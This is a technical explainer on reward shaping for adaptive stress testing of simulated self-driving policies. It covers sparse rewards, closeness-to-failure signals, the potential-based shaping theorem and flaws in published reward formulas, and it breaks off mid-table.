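# Reward Shaping in the Search for Failures of Learned Driving Policies

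## Searching a simulator for rare driving failures

Reward shaping is a technique from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer adds terms to the reward that signal progress long before the program reaches its goal. Engineers who test automated cars use the technique to train one program to make another fail. The first program controls the pedestrians, traffic or sensor errors that a simulated car encounters, and its shaped reward rises as the car gets closer to a crash.

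Researchers search for failures in a simulator because a good driving program fails so rarely that waiting for failures to occur by chance takes too long. The crashes a search finds can guide repairs. With much more work, they can also help estimate how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic.

### The driver, the simulator and the failure

A driving policy is a mapping from observations to actions (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2019), for example from camera images or radar returns to steering and braking. In a learned policy, this mapping comes from training rather than from a programmer's rules. The end-to-end systems that *Ego2Flow* (2026) describes turn raw sensor input directly into motion plans or control commands. They learn by imitation, and reinforcement learning can then refine them. Other systems are only partly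 learned. OpenPilot, the commercial driver-assistance system that Norden and colleagues tested, combines learned perception with a conventional planner. Much of the founding research on guided search tested a short hand-written formula rather than a learned policy, which matters when interpreting its numbers.

The driving policy, whatever its type, is the *system under test*. The tester keeps it fixed during the search and usually treats it as a black box, running it without inspecting its internals.

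A simulator run starts from a chosen scene and advances in small time steps. At each step the policy receives observations and acts, and the simulator updates the world. The simulator must be closed-loop, meaning that the car's braking or swerving changes what happens next. Replaying a recorded drive is not enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out that the surrounding traffic in a replay does not react to what the car does.

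*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard small example. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty neighbourhood road while a pedestrian walks across. The *search agent*, the algorithm that tries to make the car fail, picks six numbers at every time step. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Anything the search agent controls in this way is called a *disturbance*.

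The *disturbance model* is a probability distribution over disturbances, some of which are far more likely than others. In the crosswalk example, it is a bell curve centred on zero for each of the six numbers, so the pedestrian is most likely to hold a steady course and the sensor is most likely to read without error. Koren and colleagues chose that curve by hand, and they note that a real pedestrian's behaviour could also depend on the car's position and on whether the pedestrian is paying attention. Testers can also fit a disturbance model to traffic data instead of choosing one by hand.

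The driver in this example is a hand-written, modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The modified formula treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and ignores anyone still on the kerb. Its makers say that it is not safe. They wanted to show that a search could expose bad driving, and a driver with a known flaw is useful for that.

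The *failure set* is the set of outcomes that the tester wants to find, and Koren and colleagues defined it as all collisions. When the pedestrian started two metres from the centre of the car's lane, the search found a crash in which the pedestrian turned toward the car and walked into it. When the pedestrian started four metres away, the car hit a pedestrian who did almost nothing unusual, because it did not respond to people approaching from the kerb. A designer can fix that fault by widening the area the car monitors. Neither the crash from two metres nor the one that the search found in a version with two pedestrians suggests a repair.

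Koren and colleagues concluded that the failure set should contain only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal account of blame. Recent testers have moved in that direction. *Dynasto* (2026), for example, trains its search agent by giving full reward only for failures that meet a stated standard of validity. No such standard is likely to settle every case. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and it is far from obvious whether a test should count that as a failure.

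### What plain random sampling costs

The simplest test draws disturbances from the disturbance model, runs the simulator and counts. Call the *failure probability* p, the chance that a run fails when its disturbances come from the disturbance model. After N independent runs, the share that failed is an unbiased estimate of p, with standard deviation √(p(1−p)/N). What matters for a tiny p is the error relative to p itself, since an error of one in a thousand is worthless when the true value is one in ten thousand. Dividing by p gives

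relative error = √((1−p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

The tester expects to see Np failures, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures rather than the number of uneventful runs. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million runs if p is 1 in 10,000. A run at the crosswalk can last 100 time steps, so a million runs can take up to 100 million steps of simulation.

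Even this standard is lenient, because 10% is one standard deviation and roughly one campaign in three would miss by more. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) requires the error to stay within a fraction ε of p except with a small probability δ, and derives a sample size of (1−p)/(p δ ε²). With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, that is 20 million runs. The formula is conservative because it uses an inequality that holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation gives a little under four million.

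Seeing just one failure takes fewer runs, 10,000 on average, though a tester who stops at 10,000 still has a 37% chance of having seen none. In every case the number of runs needed is proportional to 1/p, so a driver that is ten times safer takes ten times as many runs to test. Developers update their software regularly, and they have to repeat the tests for each new version.

### Three goals of testing

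*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that people often group together as testing.

Falsification is the search for any sequence of disturbances that ends in the failure set. A single example proves that the system can fail, but in driving this is usually known already. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the collision. Norden and colleagues similarly complain that falsification tends to return exotic scenarios that don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

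Most-likely-failure analysis addresses that complaint by using the disturbance model. It looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that this sequence's likelihood is an upper bound, because no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to each failure individually, but not to their combined probability. A thousand different crashes, each a little less likely than the most likely one, can together be hundreds of times more likely than it.

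Acceptance and certification call for an estimate of the total probability of failure. A guided search produces failures far more often than ordinary driving would, so its raw failure count must be corrected with importance weights, which discount each run according to how strongly the search favoured it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Most work on shaped rewards for testing builds on adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision avoidance and Koren and colleagues later applied to cars. It treats the search for the most likely failure as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. In this framework, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action.

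Here the agent is the tester's search algorithm, not the car, and its actions are the disturbances. The state describes the whole simulation, including the car, and the car's reaction is part of how one state leads to the next. An episode is one run, which ends when the state enters the failure set or the run reaches its maximum number of steps.

The search agent needs very little access to the simulator. It must be able to reset the simulator, advance it one step under a chosen disturbance, and check whether the run is over. Each step returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure occurred. If the simulator hides its state, the agent can use the list of past disturbances instead, because the agent controls all the randomness and replaying the same list reproduces the same state.

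The unshaped reward has three cases.

| At this time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has entered the failure set | 0, or a fixed bonus |
| The run has reached its last step without a failure | −α, where α is a very large number |
| The run is still going | log p(x), the log-likelihood of the disturbance x in the current state |

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The rewards of a failing run therefore add up to the log-likelihood of its whole sequence of disturbances, and a run without failure gets the same kind of sum less α. If α is large enough, any failing run outranks any run that does not fail, and among failing runs the more likely one wins. The highest possible total belongs to the most likely failure. (The formula as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) print it in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* has a minus sign before the logarithm,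 which would pay the agent for unlikely disturbances. Their prose describes the reward correctly.)

The total is correct only if every step counts equally, so Lee and colleagues do not discount later rewards. The deep reinforcement learning experiments at the crosswalk, however, used a discount factor of 0.99, so a disturbance near the hundredth step counted little more than a third as much as one at the start. They also replaced the log-likelihood with a penalty based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of the model's own spread. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls with the square of that distance. Neither the plain distance nor the logarithm that Koren and colleagues used changes with the square, so both penalize one large disturbance relatively lightly and several small ones relatively heavily. For example, three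 disturbances of size 1.5 are more likely than one of size 3, because their squares add up to 6.75 rather than 9. But their plain distances add up to 4.5 rather than 3, so the single large disturbance gets the better reward.

### Why the unshaped reward gives so little guidance

Until a search agent finds a collision, every run ends with the same reward of −α, whether the car stops ten metres short of the pedestrian or ten centimetres. A reward that gives no sign of progress until a failure occurs is called a *sparse reward*.

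The agent receives the log-likelihood term at every step, but the term carries no information about how to cause a crash. Koren and Kochenderfer argue that in a mature system it even steers the search away from failures, because such a system fails only under a run of unlikely disturbances, which the term penalises. Suppose that α is 100,000 and that the penalty at each step is the disturbance's distance from the average. If a pedestrian walks straight across and the car stops properly, the agent receives −100,000. If the pedestrian veers toward the car for twenty steps, with each disturbance one unit from the average, and the car still avoids a collision, the agent receives −100,020. From those two runs the agent can learn only that veering lowers its reward. If it continues in this way, it will settle on ordinary pedestrian behaviour and may never find a collision.

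This problem depends on how well the policy drives. If ordinary disturbances are enough to cause a crash, as they were for the pedestrian who started four metres out, the likelihood term helps steer the search toward crashes.

Koren and Kochenderfer tried three search methods on the crosswalk, again with the hand-written driver. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the disturbances. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of disturbance sequences and extends the promising branches. Go-explore stores points it has already reached and restarts from them. When the pedestrian started four metres away and the reward included an added penalty for ending a run far from the car, all three methods found collisions quickly, and deep reinforcement learning found the most likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer then removed the distance penalty and moved the pedestrian back to six metres.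 Deep reinforcement learning found no failure in 100 iterations, while tree search and go-explore still found failures. When they also halved the time step, so that a run had 100 steps instead of 50, only go-explore found a failure.

This is weaker evidence for shaping than it may look, because the distance penalty and the pedestrian's starting point changed together. It is unclear how much of the collapse came from losing the penalty and how much from the harder scene. Better exploration can also handle the sparse reward without shaping, as go-explore did. The argument about sparseness requires only that failures be rare, so it should also hold for a learned policy that fails as rarely, although the iteration counts would not carry over.

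### The tester's reward and the driver's reward

Learned driving policies often have a reward of their own. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driver partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding and penalizing what the car does. Designers shape this kind of reward too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used reward shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. They point out that a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

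A mistake in the driver's reward affects how the car drives. The tester's reward doesn't change the car, but a mistake in it gives engineers a wrong picture of how the car fails. A dangerous car may then seem safe, or engineers may spend months on a crash that hardly ever happens. The discussion below covers only the tester's reward.

Knox and colleagues found it hard to separate a driver's true reward from the shaping, because nobody has written down the true objective of driving. The separation is easier in adaptive stress testing, where the three cases in the table are the true reward. A distance penalty or any other near-failure signal (a number that measures how close a run came to failing) is added to that reward, and testers can examine its effect on the search separately.

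## Choosing a signal that measures closeness to failure

The table lists seven signals that measure closeness to failure, roughly in order of how much information each needs from the simulator. In the formulas, d(t) is the distance between the car and the other road user at time t, Δt is one time step and T is the last moment of the run.

| Signal | Formula | What the simulator must expose | A dangerous case that looks safe |
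|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at the end | −d(T) | Both positions at the last step | The car brushes past a pedestrian at speed and is far down the road when the run ends |
| Inverse distance | 1/d(t) | Both positions at every step | The car is 30 metres away and driving fast toward a pedestrian it has not detected |
| Closing speed | (d(t−Δt) − d(t))/Δt | Both positions at every step | The car creeps toward a pedestrian half a metre from its bumper |
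| Time to collision | Gap ÷ closing speed | Positions, velocities and whether the paths meet | The car follows two metres behind a lorry at exactly the lorry's speed |
| Predicted collision probability | Share of predicted futures that end in a collision | The current state, plus a model of what happens next | The car is about to swerve in a way that the model never predicts |
| Margin over a safety rule | d(t) − d_safe(t), where less is worse | Positions, speeds, lanes and braking limits | The gap is long enough, but the car's cameras have lost the vehicle ahead |
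| Learned failure predictor | Log-odds of failure, given chosen inputs | Those inputs, plus examples of past failures | The coming crash is of a kind missing from the examples |

The last column matters because the search agent follows the signal and gets little reward for exploring dangerous situations in which the signal stays low.

### Distances and speeds

Distance is the easiest signal to obtain, but it ignores shape and speed. If the tester measures between centre points, a pedestrian touching the front bumper of a 4.5-metre car is more than two metres away, while one touching its door is about one metre away. Distance is also the same whether a car is approaching or leaving.

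Time to collision combines distance with closing speed. For a car following another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, compare it with two relatives that take braking into account. One is the constant deceleration that the following car needs in order to avoid a crash:

required deceleration = (v_f − v_l)² / (2 × gap),

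where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars. If the result exceeds what the brakes can deliver, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The other is time to brake, the time left before the car must brake as hard as it can. That equals the time to collision minus (v_f − v_l)/(2a), where a is the maximum deceleration. (The formula in *AuthSim* has a plus sign, which is correct only if a is a negative number.) None of the three registers any danger when a car follows too closely at a matching speed, since each depends on the difference in speed.

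Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, also tried jerk, the rate at which the car's acceleration changes. They chose it to measure passenger comfort, and it rises when a car brakes suddenly for a hazard. But if the car doesn't detect the hazard, it won't brake, so its jerk stays near zero until the impact.

### Predictions and safety rules

The direct way to estimate a collision probability is to copy the simulation at some moment, continue it many times and count the crashes, but each estimate takes many extra runs. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a method for testing end-to-end driving models that needs less computation. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles replay recorded traffic while the model drives, and the platform stores the car's path. It then compares that path with candidate paths for another vehicle and gives each candidate a collision score between 0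 and 1, which is higher for earlier collisions. The final score also takes into account how plausible and smooth the candidate path is. The collision score can be wrong because the stored path comes from a drive in which the other vehicle behaved differently. Once that vehicle changes course, the car may brake and avoid the predicted crash, or swerve into one that the comparison missed.

Names can mislead here. The "collision likelihood" in *Dynasto* is not a probability but a margin over a safety rule. When both vehicles are in the same lane and the system under test is behind, the required distance is

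d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + 0.2 v_f + 5,

with a set to 5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres. If the follower drives at 25 metres per second and the leader at 20, d_safe is 32.5 metres. The search agent receives (d_safe − d)/d_safe at every step on which the vehicles are too close, and nothing otherwise. At a gap of 13 metres that comes to 0.6.

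Yang and colleagues use three such distances instead of one. Inside the danger distance, the car cannot avoid a crash even if it brakes fully at once. The boundary distance allows for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and the safety distance also assumes very gentle braking. At every step, the search agent's reward depends on how much of its vehicle overlaps each zone, with extra weight on the boundary zone, where the car is under threat but can still respond. Their formula for the danger distance simplifies to (v_f − v_l)²/(2a), so a car is inside that distance exactly when its required deceleration exceeds its maximum. The rule adds an allowance for reaction time to the older signal.

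A tester can also learn the signal from earlier crashes. Moss (2021), in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an ordinary adaptive stress testing search and recorded the distance and closing speed at the end of every run. He fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the runs that crashed and another to those that did not. The best-fitting version of the predictor is

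δ(x) = 2 log [p(x | crash) / p(x | no crash)],

where x is the pair of measurements. The second search adds δ(x) to its reward, so a state that resembles past crashes earns a bonus and any other state a penalty.

The system under test was again the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model, now using noisy position measurements as it approached a stopped vehicle on a three-lane highway. With heavy noise, the predictor raised the search hit rate (the share of the search's own runs that ended in a crash) from 14% to 64%. With lighter noise, it raised the rate from 0.4% to 13% after learning from only three crashes. The second gain is uncertain because its standard deviation across ten random seeds was 14 percentage points. A predictor that guessed at random also raised the rate to 21% under heavy noise, but did not raise it under light noise.

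Moss reports that the predictor classified at least 98% of runs correctly in both settings, but the measurements come from the end of each run, when the distance already shows whether the vehicles have collided. The predictor therefore learned to recognize a crash, which is easier than learning to recognize what leads to one.

### One near miss, three signals

Three of these signals give very different values for the same near miss. In the crosswalk scenario from *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021), the car drives at 11.2 metres per second and the pedestrian walks at 1.0. Suppose the car never brakes and the pedestrian steps out of its path just in time. If the car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, its front corner passes 40 centimetres from the pedestrian's centre. The run ends two seconds after the car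 passes.

| Moment | Distance between centres | Inverse distance (per metre) | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second before the car passes | 11.2 m | 0.09 | 1.0 s |
| The pedestrian leaves the car's path | 6.8 m | 0.15 | 0.6 s |
| The car passes | 1.5 m | 0.67 | None |
| The run ends | 22.7 m | 0.04 | None |

Final distance gives the worst result. In the original crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues built it into the reward as follows.

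| At this time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car has hit a pedestrian | 0 |
| The run has ended without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × final distance in metres |
| The run is still going | −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance from the average |

At the end of the near miss, the agent receives −32,700. If the car had braked and stopped with its centre five metres from the pedestrian, the agent would have received −15,000. The reward therefore ranks a safe stop well above a near miss. Basing the reward on the smallest distance during the run would correct this, since the agent would then receive −11,500 for the near miss. The flaw probably did less harm in the original experiments, where the driver tended to brake for pedestrians in the road and therefore often finished the run near the crosswalk.

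Time to collision detects the danger early, but only because the table treats the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle in the lane. If the tester instead assumes that the car and the pedestrian will keep their current speed and direction, the pedestrian always clears the lane in time, so the calculation never predicts a collision and the near miss looks safe. Inverse distance requires no assumption about motion and peaks when the two are closest, but it stays above 0.3 for only about half a second, which gives the agent little warning.

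### Paying at every step or once at the end

The tester must also decide when to give the agent the signal. A signal at every step lets the agent learn which disturbance brought the pedestrian closer to the car. If the signal comes only at the end of a run, the agent needs many runs to learn which of up to a hundred disturbances made the difference.

However, rewards given at every step accumulate, so the total reflects duration as well as danger. With steps of 0.1 seconds, inverse distance adds up to 6.1 over the four seconds around the near miss, but to 8.2 when a car waits five metres from a pedestrian for four seconds. Halving the time step roughly doubles both sums but leaves a fixed collision bonus unchanged. One remedy is to reward the change in a score rather than the score itself, which is the idea behind potential functions.

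Another remedy is to give a single reward per run, based on its most dangerous moment. By that measure the near miss earns 0.67 and the patient car 0.20. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward of this kind. Its search agent chooses only where another vehicle starts and where it is heading, so there are no later decisions to reward separately. The reward is 1 if the tested car is moving and its front hits something. Without such a collision, a time to collision below three seconds earns between 0.40 and 0.85, and 0.6 seconds would earn 0.76. If nothing more serious happened, a close approach earns up to 0.3, provided that the other vehicle closed the gap by more than a metre. Without that condition, the agent could earn the reward by starting a vehicle beside the tested car and letting the two drive in parallel.

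If the signal has a cut-off, an agent that starts beyond it faces a sparse reward until it reaches the rewarded range by chance. Lu and colleagues reward the agent for times to collision of up to seven seconds, with the reward growing steeply as the time approaches zero, and give every longer time the same −1. Dynasto similarly gives no reward as long as the vehicles keep the required distance.

### How much a signal helps

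The original crosswalk study, often the starting point for claims about guided search, compares search algorithms rather than signals. Koren and colleagues write that the distance penalty speeds up the search, but every run in their comparison includes it. The penalty is certainly large enough to dominate, since each metre of final distance adds 1,000, while the likelihood penalties for an entire crash totalled between 1.7 and 161. Until the agent finds a collision, it is in effect rewarded only for finishing close to the car.

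Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning both used this reward. The results below are for the hand-written driver. A total reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

| Scene | Tree search, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Deep RL, simulator steps | Deep RL, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, two metres out | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, four metres out | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
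| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search does, but by their own figures it needed 43% in the four-metre scene. They also averaged the tree search counts over 100 searches, then multiplied the average by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Without the multiplication, deep reinforcement learning still needed clearly fewer steps in the other two scenes, but in the four-metre scene it took 43 times as many as the average tree search. The tree search count also ends at the first collision, while the deep reinforcement learning count continues until the method settles on a solution.

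The evidence is stronger that deep reinforcement learning found more likely crashes than tree search did. Tree search chose seeds for a random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly, so it could not set the sensor errors to zero, and many small errors added up to lower its reward. Koren and colleagues recalculated tree search's rewards without those errors and got −71, −15 and −104, which are still worse than deep reinforcement learning's rewards in every scene.

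In the experiment by Koren and Kochenderfer described earlier, deep reinforcement learning stopped finding crashes when the distance penalty was removed, but the pedestrian's starting point had also moved from four metres out to six. This is a more serious flaw than an ordinary change of difficulty, because the likelihood term alone leads an agent toward a crash from four metres, while a crash from six metres requires unlikely disturbances. Success from four metres is therefore not evidence that the distance penalty helped. A clean test would run both starting positions with and without the penalty. The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because the text gives 10,000 per metre and the table of settings gives 1,000.

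Go-Explore, which found crashes without the penalty even in the longest runs, keeps a pool of the places it has reached, called cells. In this version, a cell is a time step combined with a coarsely rounded disturbance, and it stores the sequence of disturbances that led there. The algorithm repeats four operations:

1. It picks a cell at random, with a preference for cells that promise a higher reward and for cells that it has visited less often.
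2. It replays the stored sequence to return to exactly that point in the simulation.
3. It continues from there with random disturbances.
4. It adds any new cells to the pool, and replaces the stored sequence for an old cell if the new one is shorter or scores better.

The algorithm favors neglected cells through a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a cell visited 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus of a cell visited once. This spreads the search out even when every run so far has ended with the same penalty. Restarting from stored points also saves the algorithm from rediscovering a long chain of unlikely disturbances each time, which helps explain why doubling the number of steps did it so little harm. The algorithm works without information about the pedestrian's position, but it requires a simulator that behaves identically when given the same disturbances.

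Go-Explore explores broadly, but in the four-metre scene it found the least likely crashes of the three algorithms. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore added a second phase, the backward algorithm, in which a neural network starts shortly before a known crash and learns to cause it again. The starting point then moves back step by step until the network controls the whole run. During this process, the network can find more likely variations of the crash. The second phase improved the crashes from every algorithm that had found one.

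A known crash can partly replace a signal that measures closeness to failure. Koren and colleagues (2021), testing a hand-written driver, used crashes from a crude simulator to guide a search in a more detailed one. When the crude simulator differed only in rounding positions and speeds to one decimal place, the guided search needed 2,840 detailed steps to find a crash, while a search from scratch needed 46,800. The crude search itself took 57,200 steps, so the method is worthwhile only when detailed steps take much more computation than crude ones.

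### Comparing signals on learned policies

Yang and colleagues ran one of the more direct comparisons of rewards on a learned policy, a highway driver trained by deep reinforcement learning. They trained four search agents for 20,000 episodes, changing only the reward, and then ran each agent 1,000 times. They counted a collision as valid if the tested car ran into another vehicle and invalid if another vehicle ran into it.

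| Signal | All collisions | Valid collisions | Average distance at cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 290 | 222 | 4.63 m |
| Time to brake | 256 | 162 | 5.57 m |
| Required deceleration | 290 | 205 | 6.86 m |
| Three safety distances | 287 | 270 | 7.22 m |

The choice of signal barely affected the number of collisions. Chance alone would make each count vary by about 14, so three of the four totals are indistinguishable. The signals differed much more in the kind of collision they produced. The label "valid" is too loose, though, because with the three safety distances the crash came an average of 0.75 seconds after the other vehicle touched the lane marking, and a good driver could not have avoided every one of those collisions. The comparison also includes no agent trained without a signal, so we can rank the four signals but can't measure how much any of them helped. The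 table reports only one set of results per signal, so we don't know how much the ranking would change if the agents were trained again.

Lu and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo, a full driving system with learned perception, on four simulated roads in San Francisco. They compared rewards based on time to collision, distance to obstacles and jerk, and found that time to collision worked best overall. This agrees with the highway results, where time to collision did well among the older signals. However, Apollo is only partly learned, and the search agent in Lu and colleagues' study changed the surroundings, for instance by adding pedestrians and vehicles, instead of driving a single opponent.

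A test by Wu and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a signal contributes. They searched for failures of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, removing one term of the search's graded reward at a time. Time to collision fell below three seconds in 10.0% of runs with the full reward, 7.1% without the time-to-collision term and 9.4% without the proximity term. Collisions in which the tested car was at fault were far rarer, at 0.71%, 0.51% and 0.40% of runs respectively. In about a thousand runs, those shares amount to roughly seven, five and four crashes, and the margins of error overlap. The signal clearly produced more of the close calls it rewarded, but it would take many more runs to tell whether it also produced more crashes.

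## Shaping that keeps the most likely failure unchanged

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A bonus for closeness can speed up the search, but a large one can push a less likely failure to the top of the ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a form of bonus that avoids this and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. In a stress test, that policy is the search agent's rule for choosing disturbances, not the driving policy under test.

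Shaping had gone wrong in an earlier experiment, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent could therefore collect a reward on every lap of a circle, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

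### The theorem and its proof

The remedy is to charge the agent as much for losing ground as it earns for gaining it. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score, and adds to each step the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the agent's discount factor. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

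For a single run the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the run has three steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent discounts each later reward by another factor of γ, so the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens in a run of any length N:

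shaped total = unshaped total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every run. All runs start in the same state, so this amount is the same for each of them and their order does not change. The order of the policies does not change either, because the value of a policy is an average over its runs.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates it with an agent that can finish in either of two states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ near 1, the last step gives about 110 in the first case and about 1,000 in the second, so the agent learns to finish in the state with no reward. With these numbers, the last step gives more in the second case whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or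 about 0.1.

Grześ therefore sets Φ to zero at the state where a run stops, even if it stops because it reached the time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave the potential in place at the time limit. This hardly matters in their experiments, because a discount factor of 0.99 over 324 steps shrinks the leftover term to about 4% of the potential. Adaptive stress testing usually does not discount, so the leftover term would keep its full size.

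The γ in the formula must also match the agent's. If a tester gave the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to an agent that discounts, such as the deep reinforcement learning agent at the crosswalk, the intermediate terms would no longer cancel, and the total would depend on the route.

### The distance between two cars as a potential

Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, applied the theorem to adaptive stress testing. Their potential is Φ(s) = −d(s), where d is the distance between the centre of the tested car and the centre of the other vehicle or pedestrian. They do not discount, so the added reward is

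F(s, s′) = d(s) − d(s′),

which is the distance closed during the step. The search agent needs no new access to the simulator, since the interface already reports the distance.

Moss and colleagues argue that the most likely failure stays optimal because the agent cannot profit from going round in a cycle. They are right about cycles, but the formula as printed applies F to the last step as well and never sets the final potential to zero. Two cars in contact still have some distance between their centres. A failing run therefore receives

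log-likelihood + d(s₀) − d(s_N),

and the last term differs from one collision to the next.

Suppose two collisions both begin with the cars 30 metres apart. In collision A, the tested car runs into the back of another car, and their centres end up 4.5 metres apart. In collision B, the cars touch side to side, with their centres 2 metres apart.

| | Collision A | Collision B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (the unshaped total) | −10 | −11 |
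| Distance between centres at contact | 4.5 m | 2 m |
| Total with the printed formula | 15.5 | 17 |
| Total with Φ = 0 at the end | 20 | 19 |

Collision A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, and the unshaped reward ranks it first, but the printed formula ranks B first. A metre at contact counts as much as one unit of log-likelihood, so with a 2.5-metre difference, a side impact could be almost 12 times less likely than a rear-end collision and still rank above it. The error would be small where every crash has roughly the same geometry, such as when a car runs into stopped traffic. It could be larger at an intersection, where cars can hit each other from many angles.

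The repair sets Φ to zero at the end of the run, which changes only the last step. That step then earns d(s_{N−1}), the whole distance that remained one step earlier, instead of d(s_{N−1}) − d(s_N). Every run now gains the same 30 points, so A ranks first again.

A tester could instead measure the gap between the two bodies rather than the distance between their centres. The gap is zero on contact, so every collision meets the condition. Runs that end without a collision would still lose one point for each metre of remaining gap, which breaks Grześ's rule but does not change the order of the collisions. Over a whole run, this version amounts to a penalty on the final gap, spread over the run's steps.

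### Penalties on the final distance

The crosswalk reward applies such a penalty once, at the end of a run, and only if the run ends without a collision. In their 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues write the penalty as α + βd, where d is the final distance, and list α as 100,000 and β as 10,000 per metre.

The distance penalty is not potential-based shaping, so the theorem does not cover it. Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward of another form can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Here the designer knows that the total for a failing run contains no distance term, so the penalty cannot change how two failures compare. It only lowers runs that are supposed to rank below every failure anyway. Koren and colleagues leave out the distance term when they argue that their reward singles out the most likely failure, but their argument still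 holds when the term is included.

They also allow an optional reward term at every step to help with training. This term also counts toward the total reward of failing runs, so it can change how failures are ranked unless it has the potential-based form.

The argument holds only if the penalty is large enough to keep every run without a failure below the most likely failure. At the crosswalk, even an α of 10,000 is far larger than the likelihood penalties for an entire crash. Moss and colleagues use no α and penalize a run without a failure only by its final distance. In their crossing-intersection scenario, the best collision that the search found had an average log-likelihood of −207. Suppose that a harmless run there has a log-likelihood of −100 and ends with the vehicles 50 metres apart. Its total reward is −150, which is higher than the collision's. An agent that maximized this reward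 perfectly could therefore choose a run without a failure.

Randomness in the agent's own choices causes a different problem. Koren and colleagues (2021) define the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward. A deep reinforcement learning agent usually varies its disturbances at random during training, so a plan that normally causes a crash will sometimes not cause one, and the expected reward includes these misses. For example, two plans might each miss once in 1,000 runs, with α and β as in the 2020 formulation.

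| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of its crash | −10 | −50 |
| Final distance when it misses | 20 m | 1 m |
| Expected reward without the distance penalty | about −110 | about −150 |
| Expected reward with the distance penalty | about −310 | about −160 |

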